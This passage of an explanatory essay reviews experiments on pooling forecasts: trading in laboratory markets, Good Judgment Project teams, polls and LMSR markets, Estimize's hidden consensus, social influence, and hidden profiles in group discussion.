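Prices did much better in an experiment by Palan, Huber and Senninger (2019), *Aggregation mechanisms for crowd predictions*. Groups of eight students in Innsbruck estimated the value of four jars of coins, worth €25 on average. Everyone handled each jar for 15 seconds. Two students then learned nothing more, two learned the number of €1 coins, two learned the numbers of €1 and 20-cent coins, and two learned the numbers of €1, 20-cent and 5-cent coins. Nobody learned the number of 1-cent coins. The roles rotated between jars, so everyone was among the best informed once.

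The students wrote down their estimates and then traded the jars. Half the groups used a continuous double auction, which works like Polymarket's order book. The other half used a call auction, which collects sealed orders and executes them at a single price.

After the first three minutes of trading, the midpoint between the best buy and sell offers in the double auction was 4.3% below the true value, in logarithmic terms. The median of the written estimates was 16.1% too low, the call auction price 16.7% and the mean of the estimates 20.9%. The double auction was more accurate than each of the others by a statistically significant margin, and it remained more accurate when Palan and colleagues used the closing price or the average price instead of the midpoint.

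The double auction could do this without anyone making difficult inferences. Most people underestimated the value of the jars, which pulled down the mean and median estimates, but the two best-informed traders could add up nearly all the money. They knew that one jar, worth €24.51, contained at least €23.25, so buying it for €18 was a sure profit, and they would bid against each other and push the price up. The price needed only to reflect what these two knew, whereas the gene experiment had no such traders, and participants had to combine results from several people.

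Only the best-informed traders earned more than everyone else, by about 3.3%. Students who knew about the €1 coins, or about the €1 and 20-cent coins, did no better than students who knew only what they had felt in their hands. Students also learned from trading, correcting about 22% of their initial error after the first period and about 7% more after the second.

Palan and colleagues compared trading with averages of separate estimates and didn't include a treatment in which the students talked. Talking would probably have worked well. The 1-cent coins made up only 4% of the total value, so if the best-informed student had read out her three numbers, the whole group would have been about as accurate as the double auction, but she would have lost the information advantage she could profit from.

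### A classic result that mostly failed to replicate

Much of the confidence in laboratory markets goes back to *Rational Expectations and the Aggregation of Diverse Information in Laboratory Security Markets* (Plott and Sunder, 1988). In the experiment, one of three states, X, Y or Z, was true. If it was X, for example, half of the traders learned that it was not Y and the other half learned that it was not Z. Their clues were complementary, like those of the two experts who have each ruled out a rival explanation, but the traders knew how the experimenters handed out the clues.

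Suppose an asset is equally likely to be worth 50, 240 or 490, and its true value is 50. Traders who know that it is not worth 240 have an expected value of 270, and those who know that it is not worth 490 have an expected value of 145. Anyone who knew that it was not worth 50 would have an expected value of 365. If nobody is willing to pay between 270 and 365, then nobody knows that the value is not 50, so it must be 50. To work this out, traders have to notice that nobody is buying at those prices. If they use only their own clues, the price settles at 270.

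Plott and Sunder reported that prices came close to fully pooling traders' clues when the asset was worth the same to every trader, or when its worth differed between traders but each state had its own contract. Prices didn't pool the clues when the asset's worth differed and there was only one contract.

Corgnet, Deck and colleagues (2019) repeated the two successful versions in *Reconsidering Rational Expectations and the Aggregation of Diverse Information in Laboratory Security Markets*. They preregistered the study, kept the original's parameters and hand-run trading, and ran four times as many sessions, using 144 students. They couldn't reproduce the finding. Assuming that traders use only their own clues predicted price levels slightly better than assuming that they pool everything (p = 0.048). By the seventh period of one market, a contract that should have traded at 230 under full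 pooling averaged 215 in the original session and 98 in the four new ones.

Corgnet and colleagues then tried a design that neither original version had used, with a contract for each state and the same payouts for every trader, as in many prediction markets. The published version of their paper, *When Do Security Markets Aggregate Dispersed Information?* (2023), reports robust evidence that these markets do pool the clues. It still concludes that pooling is fragile and should be expected only in limited circumstances.

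Almenberg's private markets also had both of these features, and half of them failed. The kind of evidence probably explains much of this. In Plott and Sunder's task, every clue was correct, the clues together determined the answer, and six traders held each one, so no single trader could keep a clue out of the price by misreading it. In the gene experiment, each test result went to only one student and might be wrong, and all seven results together still left some doubt. Most questions that professional forecasters work on resemble the gene experiment in these respects.

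Trading is even less likely to reveal all the evidence when probabilities are vague. In the 2024 version of their work on traders who dislike betting on such probabilities, Galanis and colleagues found that the opening price can influence how much of the evidence trading reveals, even though the operator who sets it knows nothing about the outcome. They confirmed this in laboratory prediction markets.

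### What an onlooker can read from the trades

A market's past prices can also convey less information than its traders' offers. In *Group Prediction in Information Markets With and Without Trading Information*, Tila and Porter studied forecasters who had no evidence of their own and watched a market of eight traders. The contract paid 100 or nothing, and each trader had a clue that was right two times out of three. Forecasters who saw a chart of past transaction prices, which is closer to what most real prediction markets show the public, predicted the outcome less accurately than those who saw every offer to buy or sell as it came in.

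In some markets, half of the traders were manipulators, who also earned a bonus for bringing the forecasters' predictions close to a target. The target was the contract's true value in half of the rounds and the opposite in the rest. In these markets, forecasters who saw only the price chart did no better than chance, while those who watched all the offers could still get useful information from the market. Tila and Porter had some of the chart readers predict in groups of three. The groups did no better than individuals, and they did worse in the markets without manipulators. All three members saw the same chart, so they had no separate evidence to share.

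## Teams, lone forecasters and markets in the Good Judgment Project

People who forecast real events can look for evidence, so members of a group usually have some to share. Much of what researchers know about whether sharing it helps comes from a tournament that ran from 2011 to 2015. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, had five university-based groups compete at forecasting world events. Each group recruited its own forecasters, combined their forecasts as it liked and submitted probabilities on questions such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 1 January 2012. IARPA scored every group the same way.

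The winner was the Good Judgment Project, which the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers ran from the University of Pennsylvania. According to the book *Superforecasting*, as quoted by the blog Slate Star Codex (2016), the project beat the official control group by 60% in the first year and by 78% in the second, after which IARPA dropped the other groups. Those margins reflect everything the project did at once, including its recruitment, training, teams and formulas. But the project also randomly assigned its forecasters to different ways of working, which allows some of these factors to be studied separately.

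### Alone, with the crowd's numbers, or in a team

*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) covers the project's first two years. Recruits had at least a bachelor's degree and took about two hours of psychological and political tests before starting. Of the 2,246 who began the first year, 653 traded in a prediction market and the other 1,593 submitted probabilities in one of three ways.

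Independent forecasters worked alone. Crowd-belief forecasters also worked alone but could see the distribution of other people's forecasts. Team forecasters worked in groups of up to 25 on a website where they could post news, explain their forecasts and criticize each other's reasoning. The site did not systematically display teammates' forecasts, so team members learned mainly what the others chose to write. Within each condition, the project randomly gave a third of the forecasters 45 minutes of training in probability, a third training in imagining scenarios, and the rest no training.

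The project paid everyone who forecast at least 25 questions the same fee, $150 in the first year and $250 in the second, regardless of accuracy. Leaderboards named the most accurate 10% of forecasters in each condition. Teams also saw team scores, which the project based on the median member rather than the mean to encourage harmony. A trader who shares evidence before trading on it gives up a profit, but these forecasters lost no money by sharing. Teammates still competed for places on the individual leaderboard.

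The project's Brier scores are on the doubled scale, from 0 to 2, so a 50% forecast scores 0.5. Mellers and colleagues used questions that stayed open for at least a month and averaged the scores separately for forecasts made at different stages of that period.

| Forecasters | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1, untrained, alone | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Year 1, untrained, crowd-belief | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
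| Year 1, untrained, team | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Year 1, probability training, alone | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| Year 1, probability training, crowd-belief | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.23 |
| Year 1, probability training, team | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| Year 2, untrained, alone | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Year 2, untrained, team | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Year 2, probability training, alone | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Year 2, probability training, team | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |

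In the last week of a question in Year 1, untrained forecasters scored 0.31 if they worked alone, 0.30 if they saw the crowd's forecasts and 0.22 if they belonged to a team (lower is better). Someone who always put about 61% on the right answer would score 0.31, and someone who always put 67% on it would score 0.22. Over the whole year, team members were more accurate than forecasters who saw the crowd's forecasts, who were more accurate than those who worked alone (p < 0.001 for both differences).

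The untrained teams started the year's questions no better than the crowd-belief forecasters but pulled ahead as the weeks passed, as one would expect if teammates shared news when they found it. In Year 2, trained teams' advantage over trained individuals also grew, from 0.02 to 0.08. But the untrained teams that year were already 0.08 ahead in the first week, before there was much news to share.

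In the last week of a question, seeing the crowd's forecasts improved scores by 0.06 for forecasters with probability training and by 0.01 for untrained forecasters. Being in a team improved trained forecasters' scores by 0.10. The training included advice to average estimates from several sources, which may have taught people how to use the crowd's forecasts. The difference between trained and untrained forecasters could also be noise, since each of these groups had fewer than 200 people.

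Talking can't help when nobody on the team has the relevant evidence. One question asked whether a confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill a civilian by the end of 2011. The best forecasters started at about 20%, the usual rate for such events, and lowered their estimates as time passed. On 11 December, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 1.44 on the question, worse than the 1.31 scored by untrained people working alone.

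### Evidence, effort and team training

Besides a place to talk, the project gave team members a shared score to care about and taught them how to keep up standards of evidence, explain their forecasts and criticize constructively. They also updated slightly more often, making 1.5 forecasts per question against 1.3 for everyone else. Because of random assignment, the people in each condition were probably alike at the start. But the experiment can't show which of these differences made the teams more accurate, because no condition gave the team training to people working alone or let a team talk without it.

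Mellers and colleagues credit the members who shared information, encouraged one another and discussed the issues. Their main evidence is that team members who wrote more comments were more accurate. The correlation between comments and Brier scores, where lower scores are better, was −0.19 in the first year and −0.22 in the second. These correlations account for only about 4% or 5% of the variation in accuracy between members. They are also a poor guide to the value of exchanging evidence, because they show how accuracy varied with writing comments, not with reading them. Keen forecasters probably comment more and also do more research, which could explain some of the correlation.

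Horowitz and colleagues avoid this problem in *What Makes Foreign Policy Teams Tick* by comparing whole teams. They analysed the text of the teams' conversations and found that more cooperative teams did better, as did teams that reasoned more explicitly in probabilities. However, teams were not assigned to be cooperative, and capable people may find it easier to cooperate.

A later re-analysis of the project's data divided forecasting error into bias (leaning too high or too low), noise (scatter unrelated to the outcome) and lack of information. According to a summary on the blog Entropic Thoughts, most of the improvement from teams came from reduced noise, because members could keep each other from overreacting to insignificant news, and a smaller part came from better information. This suggests that learning new facts was not the main benefit of teamwork, though noise reduction and information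 sharing are hard to separate in practice. For example, a teammate who points out that an alarming headline repeats last month's news is reducing noise by sharing evidence.

The value of training is also uncertain. Mellers and colleagues found that the 45-minute probability module improved accuracy in both years. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) compares forecasters who joined in the second, third or fourth season, 214 with probability training and 199 without. The trained forecasters' written explanations contained more statistical reasoning and more facts, but their forecasts were not significantly more accurate. Neither result concerns the extra instruction that only teams received.

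### A dispute about choosing questions and waiting

Forecasters in the tournament decided which questions to answer and when. Hauenstein and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Role of Teams and Training in Geopolitical Forecasting*, argue that this freedom distorted the results. They re-analysed the first two years with item response theory, a method used in testing to estimate ability from answers to questions of different difficulty. When they controlled for variables such as question choice and timing, the effects of teams and training on estimated ability shrank or largely disappeared, and in some cases reversed.

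Timing alone makes a large difference to the scores. Untrained lone forecasters in Year 1 improved by 0.13 between the first and last weeks of a question, more than the 0.09 gap between them and team members at the end. If a team merely prompts its members to forecast later or skip hard questions, they will look more skilful than they are. Team members attempted fewer questions than lone forecasters.

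The original analysis dealt with part of this criticism. Mellers and colleagues compared scores within each question, so that forecasters would not look skilled just for answering easy questions. The team effect remained after they controlled for the date of each person's first forecast and the number of updates. In *Adversarial Collaboration on the Forecaster Benefits of Teams and Training*, Mellers also rejects the premise of the criticism, arguing that choosing well which questions to answer and when to forecast is one of the skills an accurate forecaster needs.

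She has a point about investors and others who can choose what to forecast. But an intelligence agency that needs an answer to a particular question today can't use a forecaster's skill at knowing when to wait. To find out whether exchanging evidence improves a given forecast, we need the comparison that Hauenstein and colleagues were trying to make.

Mellers has proposed settling the matter with them through a joint experiment. Every forecaster would answer every question within the same period, and the researchers would again vary teams and training. This would rule out question choice and timing as explanations. It would still not separate the effect of exchanging evidence from the effects of encouragement and any shared score, unless members of some teams could encourage each other without discussing the evidence.

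### Team polls against market prices

All the scores so far are for individual forecasters. A market produces a single price, so to compare a team with a market, researchers have to combine the team members' forecasts into one. Sharing information may improve this combined forecast less than it improves each person's own, because averaging the forecasts of people who never talk already pools some of what they know.

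The project tested prediction markets against prediction polls, in which people submit probabilities, are scored for accuracy and have their forecasts combined by a formula. In Scientific American, the project's researchers trace the idea of polls to methods developed for weather forecasters. Atanasov, Rescober and colleagues compared polls with markets in *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017), using forecasts from more than 2,400 people on 261 events over two seasons. They randomly assigned people to a play-money market with an order book, an independent poll or a team poll.

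In both seasons, market prices were more accurate than the simple average of the poll forecasts. Team polls beat the market once the researchers gave less weight to old forecasts and more to people with good records, then recalibrated the combined forecast. The polls' advantage was greatest at the start of long-running questions.

The recalibration step usually makes the combined forecast more extreme. If p is the average probability, the formula replaces it with

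pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

where a is a number that the researchers estimate from earlier seasons. With a = 2, an average of 70% becomes 84%. That is also the pooled probability when two forecasters with even starting odds both say 70% on the strength of separate facts. With a = 1 the average stays at 70%, which is correct if both of them read the same announcement. Choosing a is therefore partly a guess about how much of the forecasters' evidence overlaps. It also corrects for errors in individual estimates, which tend to pull them towards the middle of the scale.

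If teammates share their evidence, the formula should have less to add. The project's estimates for the fourth season fit this, with a best value of a of 1.5 for ordinary teams and 1.32 for teams of superforecasters, the project's top performers. A season earlier, the researchers had used a value of 2 for traders who never talked to each other. The values came from different crowds and two different seasons, so other differences may have contributed.

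Satopää and colleagues (2015), in *Partial Information Framework*, tried to estimate the overlap directly by modelling 100 of the project's forecasters: 36 who worked alone, 33 in ordinary teams and 31 superforecasters. They expected teammates to share more information than strangers and superforecasters to have the most, and concluded that their model captured real structure in the data. Teammates may also share mistakes. Mellers and colleagues point out that errors should balance out in the average when people work independently. If teammates talk each other into the same mistake, averaging won't remove it.

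The 2017 experiment can't show that exchanging information beat trading on prices, because the team polls also differed from the market in how they ranked people and combined forecasts. To explain the result, Pavel Atanasov, who led the study, said in Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets* that a market gives more weight to skilled people through their earnings and that the project's formula did the same for the polls. He also said that the study left out the superforecasters, so their talent can't explain the result.

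### Asking the traders what they believed

In the third season, the project ran an experiment that varied the method of combining forecasts without letting anyone exchange evidence. Dana, Atanasov and colleagues (2019), in *Are markets more accurate than polls?*, studied 535 people whom the project had randomly assigned to a market with an order book. Traders had to state their probability for the event before each order, so the researchers could compare the market's forecasts with forecasts based on the stated probabilities. Both came from the same people, who had seen the same prices and orders. The comparison covers 113 yes-or-no questions and about 37,000 completed orders.

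The simple average of the stated beliefs had a Brier score of 0.283 on the scale from 0 to 2, while the market price scored 0.227. Dana and colleagues then applied the project's formula one step at a time. Keeping only the most recent 20% of the beliefs lowered the score to 0.249, giving more weight to people with good records lowered it to 0.217, and making the average more extreme lowered it to 0.210. This final score was slightly better than the market price's, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.15).

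The formula improved the score by 0.073 without adding any information. If a team poll beats a market only with the formula, the formula may therefore explain the win. But the traders saw the market price before they stated their beliefs, so the result doesn't show that simply asking people would work as well without a market. They also had no reason to lie, since their $250 gift card did not depend on their reports.

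The average of the price and the combined beliefs also scored 0.210, and it beat the price alone much more consistently (p = 0.004), doing better on 85% of the questions, so the traders must have known things that the price did not reflect. A trader who thinks an event is 80% likely when the price is 60 has no reason to offer 80, and she may not want to tie up her money for months. The correlation between traders' order prices and their stated beliefs was only 0.66.

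Dana and colleagues tested whether unmatched orders, which do not move the price, held the information missing from it. Adding the beliefs behind those orders made no difference. The gain from asking traders for their beliefs was largest when the gap between offers to buy and sell was wide and when the question was far from its deadline. In the first half of the time a question was open, the combined beliefs scored 0.232 and the price 0.271 (lower is better). In the second half, the price was slightly more accurate, at 0.185 against 0.191.

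The team polls in the 2017 study also had their biggest advantage over markets early on. Information exchange may not be the reason, since Dana and colleagues found an early advantage among traders who never spoke to each other. Order-book markets seem to be weak when a deadline is distant, so almost any reasonable way of combining fresh forecasts may beat them then.

### Superforecasters in teams

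At the end of the first year, the project put the five most accurate people from each of its twelve conditions, 60 superforecasters in all, into five teams of twelve. They did not slip back towards the average, as they would have if their success had been luck. Their scores improved from 0.25 in the first week of a question to 0.19 in the middle and 0.07 in the last week, when trained ordinary teams scored 0.16. Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The psychology of intelligence analysis*, also found that skill was surprisingly consistent over the two years. In their data on 743 participants, accuracy was associated with cognitive ability, political knowledge, open-mindedness, training and teamwork.

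The superforecasters' scores can't show how much they gained from each other, because they all worked in elite teams and none worked alone for comparison. They were also more diligent, making 7.8 forecasts per question while regular teams averaged 1.6. Their new title may have motivated them as much as their teammates did. Hauenstein and colleagues add that superforecasters differ from others in how strategically they respond, which makes it hard to identify the source of their success.

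Separating the effects of talent and teamwork requires some superforecasters to work without teammates, and by its fourth season the project had enough superforecasters to try this. In *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2024), Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues compared 139 superforecasters in ten teams with 122 who traded individually in an LMSR market. They also compared two larger crowds of ordinary forecasters, 430 in team polls and 404 in an LMSR market. Most of the ordinary forecasters were new that season, and the researchers assigned them at random.

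The market in this comparison was stronger than the one in the 2017 study. In the third season, the project had randomly assigned more than 1,300 traders to either a market with an order book or one with an LMSR market maker. Over 147 questions, the LMSR market scored 0.211 and the order-book market 0.245, making the LMSR's score 14% lower, and so better (p = 0.024). The order book did worst on questions with few traders, and the LMSR's advantage was greatest soon after a question opened. This supports Robin Hanson's stated reason for inventing the LMSR, and it suggests that the team polls did better in the earlier study partly because they were compared with a weak type of market.

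The fourth season had 136 questions. These scores are for each crowd's single combined forecast, with a simple average of the team members' latest forecasts alongside the full formula:

| Crowd | LMSR market price | Team poll, simple average | Team poll, full formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary forecasters | 0.215 | 0.228 | 0.203 |
| Superforecasters | 0.173 | 0.166 | 0.156 |

Using superforecasters improved the score by about 0.045 on average (p < 0.001), whether they traded in markets or talked in teams. Team polls with the full formula beat markets by about 0.015, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.13). Given the standard error, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from a 0.035 advantage for team polls to a very slight advantage for markets, so the experiment neither found a clear winner nor showed that the two are equal. Among ordinary forecasters, who were mostly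 assigned at random, team discussion followed by simple averaging produced a worse forecast than the market price, so the teams' lead came from the formula.

The superforecasters' market might have done better still if its prices had been made more extreme. When Atanasov and colleagues applied this correction, using the same value of a (1.32) as for the superforecasters' polls, the market's score improved from 0.173 to 0.161, only 0.005 behind the superforecasters' teams. That value would also have been the best choice for the previous season's LMSR market, so they didn't need hindsight to choose it.

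The market's cautious prices may have come from its settings. Its liquidity parameter b was 250, and each trader began with $10,000 in play money to spread over more than a hundred questions. By the LMSR formula, a trader who put the whole $10,000 into a single new question could move its price only from $50 to about $66. To move the price further, someone with decisive evidence would have needed earlier winnings or other traders who agreed with her, whereas in a team she could have shared the evidence directly.

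The comparison between the two groups of superforecasters is also weaker because the project did not assign them at random. Of the 107 who returned from the previous year, 85 chose to stay in team polls and 22 chose the market. The project placed most newly qualified superforecasters in the format they already knew, and all 82 who had qualified as traders went to the market. Most people may therefore have worked in the format that suited them best. This would have helped both groups, though Atanasov and colleagues think letting people choose probably favoured the polls a little.

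In the previous season, when every superforecaster was in a team, newcomers who had qualified as traders did about as well as those who had qualified in individual or team polls. There were only 21 of these former traders, but nothing in the data suggests that people who use evidence well alone use it badly together. Among ordinary forecasters, rankings were less consistent between seasons in markets than in polls (correlations of 0.20 and 0.38), probably because a single large bet can greatly raise or lower a trader's results for the year.

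Atanasov and colleagues took random pairs of the ten elite superforecaster teams, 24 to 28 people per pair, and averaged their forecasts without weighting. The pairs scored 0.176 on average, and every pair tested beat the fully weighted forecast of all 430 ordinary team members. Members had a reason not to share information with other teams, so evidence moved freely only within groups of about a dozen, and averaging then combined the two teams' forecasts.

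### Who picks the forecasters

Hanson, who was on a rival team in the tournament, discussed these results in *Elite-Only Financial Markets* on his blog, Overcoming Bias. He notes that his LMSR did about as well as a complicated method of combining polls. He also lists the benefit of teams among the findings, but the 2024 comparison can't show what teams added, because it compared team polls with markets and did not include polls of ordinary people forecasting alone.

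Hanson accepts that a manager with a large pool of forecasters and trusted staff should employ a small elite. He is more interested in public institutions, where people distrust each other's motives, and he worries about whoever chooses the elite. He imagines a stock market in which only the top 2% of contestants in a trading competition may speculate. Prices might become more accurate, but the body that certified the contestants would come under pressure to favour some groups and protect insiders. The pressure would be greater if markets helped settle questions of law, policy or science. He recommends letting as many people as possible, including foreigners, trade in markets used for these purposes.

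The same worry applies to the formula behind a team poll, because somebody has to decide how much weight each forecaster gets and how far to push the average towards 0 or 100%. Hanson points out that a market doesn't need an official to make its prices more extreme, since traders who notice that prices are too cautious can profit by correcting them. Traders in the project's own LMSR market had not fully made this correction.

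## Groups that did worse, or no better, after exchanging views

Joining a team made the Good Judgment Project's forecasters more accurate as individuals. But people who consult a crowd usually want a single combined forecast, and exchanging views can affect its accuracy differently. The clearest evidence comes from Estimize, a website where anyone can forecast companies' quarterly earnings per share. Estimize averages the forecasts into a consensus.

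In Estimize's early years, before forecasting a company's earnings, users could open a page that showed the current consensus and everyone's forecasts. *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds* (Da and Huang, 2019) used records of who had opened the page to study 38,115 forecasts of 2,147 earnings announcements between March 2012 and March 2015. On a typical announcement, about 36% of forecasts came from users who had looked at the page.

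Forecasts made after looking at others' forecasts were about 0.7 cents more accurate than other forecasts of the same earnings announcement. But the consensus was less accurate when more forecasters looked. Da and Huang estimate that if everyone looked, the consensus would be up to 3.8 cents further from the truth than if nobody did, a large difference when the median error was 3 cents. However, this estimate compares different announcements, and some companies are harder to forecast than others. When Da and Huang measured errors relative to those of Wall Street analysts, the difference shrank to about 0.8 cents.

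Da and Huang also split the forecasts of each announcement by whether the user had looked at the page, and averaged each group. The average from users who hadn't looked was more accurate 59% of the time. This comparison is a little unfair, because most users hadn't looked, so their average usually contained more forecasts. Users may also choose to look only when they know little. To deal with these problems, Da and Huang needed to decide at random who could see the page.

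### Hiding the consensus

Estimize agreed to an experiment in the second and third quarters of 2015. For randomly chosen companies, randomly chosen visitors got a blind page that hid Estimize's consensus and other users' forecasts, though they could still see Wall Street's consensus. Da and Huang paired each blind forecast with one made within 24 hours by a user who had the full page, so the blind and full-page averages contained the same number of forecasts. They kept the 103 announcements with at least 15 pairs.

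The users with the full page were again slightly more accurate as individuals, by about 0.2 cents, and their forecasts were closer together. But the average of the blind forecasts was closer to actual earnings than the full-page average in 62 of 103 cases, where about 52 would be expected by chance.

In a pilot covering 13 of these announcements, Da and Huang also let blind users see the full page and revise their forecasts after submitting them. The average of the blind forecasts was more accurate than the average of the revised ones for ten announcements, less accurate for two and equally accurate for one. But most of the ten differences in its favor were tiny. By the figures that Da and Huang report for each company, the blind average's error was 3.2 cents lower in total across those ten announcements and 3.2 cents higher in total across the other two, with nearly all of the latter coming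 from the drug company Gilead.

The pilot convinced Estimize, which in November 2015 began hiding other people's forecasts until a user had submitted her own. It also told users that a forecast could improve the consensus even if it was less accurate than their peers' average. Over the following year, Estimize's consensus beat Wall Street's 64% of the time, up from 57% for the same companies before the experiment. Some of that gain could have come from changes in Estimize's users or on Wall Street, since Estimize switched every company at once. The gain was smaller for announcements with more than 30 forecasts.

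### How individuals can improve while the average gets worse

Suppose a company is about to announce earnings of 100 cents per share, and four analysts privately estimate 92, 104, 102 and 102. Their average is exactly right, because the first analyst's low estimate offsets the three high ones.

Now suppose they publish in turn, and each analyst after the first forecasts the midpoint between her own estimate and the average of the forecasts already published. The second publishes 98, the third 98.5 and the fourth about 99.1. These three are closer to the truth than they would have been alone, and the first is no further away. But the average of the four forecasts is 96.9, about 3 cents too low. The first analyst's low estimate pulled down the other three forecasts, so all four are wrong in the same direction and their errors no longer cancel.

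Da and Huang explain their results with a formula for this effect:

error of the average = average individual error − diversity

Errors here are squared, and diversity is the average squared distance between the forecasts and their mean. In the example, the private estimates have an average individual error of 22 and a diversity of 22, so the error of their mean is 0. The published forecasts have an average individual error of about 18 and a diversity of about 8, so the error of their mean is about 10. The analysts' individual forecasts became somewhat more accurate, but diversity fell by much more than their average error did.

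An outsider who knew the analysts' habit could correct for it by working out their private estimates. The second analyst's 98 is halfway between 92 and 104, so her private estimate must have been 104. But on a real site, nobody knows how much weight each user gives to the others.

Da and Huang measured users' influence by tracking whose forecasts others viewed, using the algorithm Google developed to rank web pages. The influential users were no more accurate than the rest, but when they forecast above the consensus, the final consensus tended to rise. Da and Huang note that overconfident users can help here, because they put more weight on their own information and so bring more of it into the average.

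Pilgrim and Becker (2024), in *Individuals, Crowds, and the Network Dynamics of Belief Accuracy*, rearrange the same formula to describe what happens when people talk. The change in average individual error equals the change in the group's error plus the change in diversity. If views converge, individuals become more accurate on average unless the group's error rises by at least as much as diversity falls. Pilgrim and Becker re-analysed six earlier experiments with 2,236 trials, each a single estimate by one group, and found that diversity fell in 90% of them. The formula holds for any set of numbers, so the data can only show how often people converge. The formula helps explain why participants can honestly report that a discussion helped them when it did not improve the group's forecast.

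### Seeing other people's estimates in the laboratory

Estimize's switch to blind estimates had some experimental precedent. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues put 144 students in Zurich into groups of 12 and asked them factual questions, such as how many murders Switzerland registered in 2006. Each student gave five estimates per question and earned money for every one within 40% of the truth, with more for closer answers. Between rounds, students saw either nothing about the others' estimates, the group's average, or everyone's estimates, depending on the question.

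Students who saw other people's answers moved towards them. Despite the paper's title, the group's error did not rise, and there is only weak evidence that it fell slightly. Seeing the answers still made the group a worse source of advice. By the fifth round, the students largely agreed and were more confident, but they were about as wrong as before, and the truth was nearer the edge of their range of answers.

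Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, randomly assigned people to one of three kinds of group. In decentralized groups everyone had the same number of contacts, in centralized groups one member had far more influence than the others, and in control groups people revised their answers without seeing anyone else's. The average estimate of the decentralized groups became more accurate, because people with better estimates tended to change them less and so pulled the others towards the truth. In centralized groups, the average improved only when the central person happened to pull it in the right direction.

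The network doesn't explain why Lorenz and colleagues found no clear improvement, because everyone in their groups had equal access too. Becker and colleagues simulated that 2011 experiment with their own model and concluded that it was too small to detect a gain of the size they would expect. The gain still may not be dependable, because when Becker later ran a similar experiment on financial forecasts, individuals improved but the groups' averages barely changed.

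The questions also matter. The Zurich students often got the order of magnitude wrong. Switzerland registered 198 murders in 2006, but the mean of their first answers was 838 because a few huge guesses outweighed many low ones. Lorenz and colleagues therefore measured each group's accuracy with the geometric mean, which was 174 for this question.

*The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022) argues that such skewed guesses explain much of the conflict between earlier studies. The paper re-analysed four experiments with 2,885 participants. When the first estimates had a long tail of wild guesses, groups did better if influence was concentrated in a few people, because an equal average gives the wild guesses too much weight. When the first estimates were more evenly spread, equal influence was better. Probability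 forecasts can't go above 100%, so nobody can be wrong by a factor of a thousand, as they can when guessing the number of assaults or the size of a population. Concentrating influence is therefore less useful to a group that forecasts probabilities.

Incentives may also matter. According to *Self-serving incentives impair collective decisions by increasing conformity* (2019), seeing others' answers made a crowd less accurate when people were paid for their own accuracy. Paying them for the group's accuracy instead made their answers more diverse and the crowd more accurate. Lorenz and colleagues paid for individual accuracy, and Estimize's points also reward individuals.

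### Hidden profiles

In these experiments, people mostly saw each other's numbers without the reasons. Discussion lets them exchange reasons too, but groups tend to talk mostly about what everyone already knows. Psychologists call a problem a hidden profile when the facts that all members share point to the wrong answer and the facts that would correct it are scattered among individual members.

In the original 1985 experiment, Garold Stasser and William Titus asked groups of four students to choose the best of three candidates for student body president. When every member had read everything, more than 80% of the groups chose the best candidate. Other groups had a "hidden profile", meaning that the best candidate's strengths were divided among the members so that each knew only some of them. Fewer than a quarter of these groups chose him, although their members together had all the facts.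 In 2012, Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod combined 65 such studies and found that groups with a hidden profile were about eight times less likely to find the right answer than groups whose members all had the full information.

Suppose three people are forecasting whether a ferry terminal will open on time, starting from even odds. All three know the same two encouraging facts, and each also knows a different discouraging fact. Each encouraging fact doubles the odds, each discouraging one halves them, and the facts are independent given the outcome. Each person therefore has odds of 2 to 1, or 67%. The pooled probability is 33%, because two doublings and three halvings leave odds of 1 to 2. If they discuss only the two facts they share, they will raise their forecasts to 80%.

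Combining their forecasts by formula doesn't help either. The average is 67%, and the Good Judgment Project's formula for making averages more extreme, with a = 2, would raise it to 80%. But if the three knew the information structure, they could learn more from one another's probabilities than they did from this conversation. The shared facts alone justify 80%, so a forecaster who says 67% must know something discouraging. Her colleagues still couldn't tell whether she knew the same thing they did, which is one reason to ask her.

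### Too much weight on the official report

Prediction markets may not cure hidden profiles. Qiu, Cheng and Pu (2017), in *"Hidden Profiles" in Corporate Prediction Markets*, show that a market can give too much weight to shared information even when every trader weighs it correctly. Markets do let an employee with bad news profit from it without contradicting her boss in a meeting. Bo Cowgill, an economic analyst at Google, made this case for the company's internal prediction markets, where people traded anonymously.

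In one model, all the traders see the same public information, such as an official report, and each also has private information. Each trader combines the two correctly but learns nothing from the price. Because every trader's estimate includes the same report, the market counts it several times.

Suppose four employees forecast a product's sales, each using the same report and one piece of private information, all equally reliable. Each employee gives the report half the weight. If the price settles at the average of their estimates, the report has half the weight in the price too, but it should have a fifth because it is one of five pieces of evidence. If the employees share their information in pairs, each has the report and two private pieces, so the report's weight falls to a third. If all four share, it falls to the correct fifth.

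In the model of Qiu and colleagues, a more precise report can make the price less accurate when the report is still fairly noisy, because traders rely on it more and the market magnifies its errors. More precise private information always makes the price more accurate. Qiu and colleagues also show that sharing information through social ties may correct the excess weight traders put on the report.

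The crucial assumption is that traders can't infer each other's information from the price. In Ostrovsky's model they can, and an informed trader would correct a price that gave too much weight to the report. Real traders can probably infer some of it, judging by the laboratory markets where students pooled only part of what they knew.

The solution also requires employees to share their private information, and groups with hidden profiles are bad at this. If colleagues discuss only the official report, the price will not improve. Showing them each other's estimates, as Estimize's old page did, would not be enough either, because every estimate already reflects the report.

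### Small trials of talking against trading

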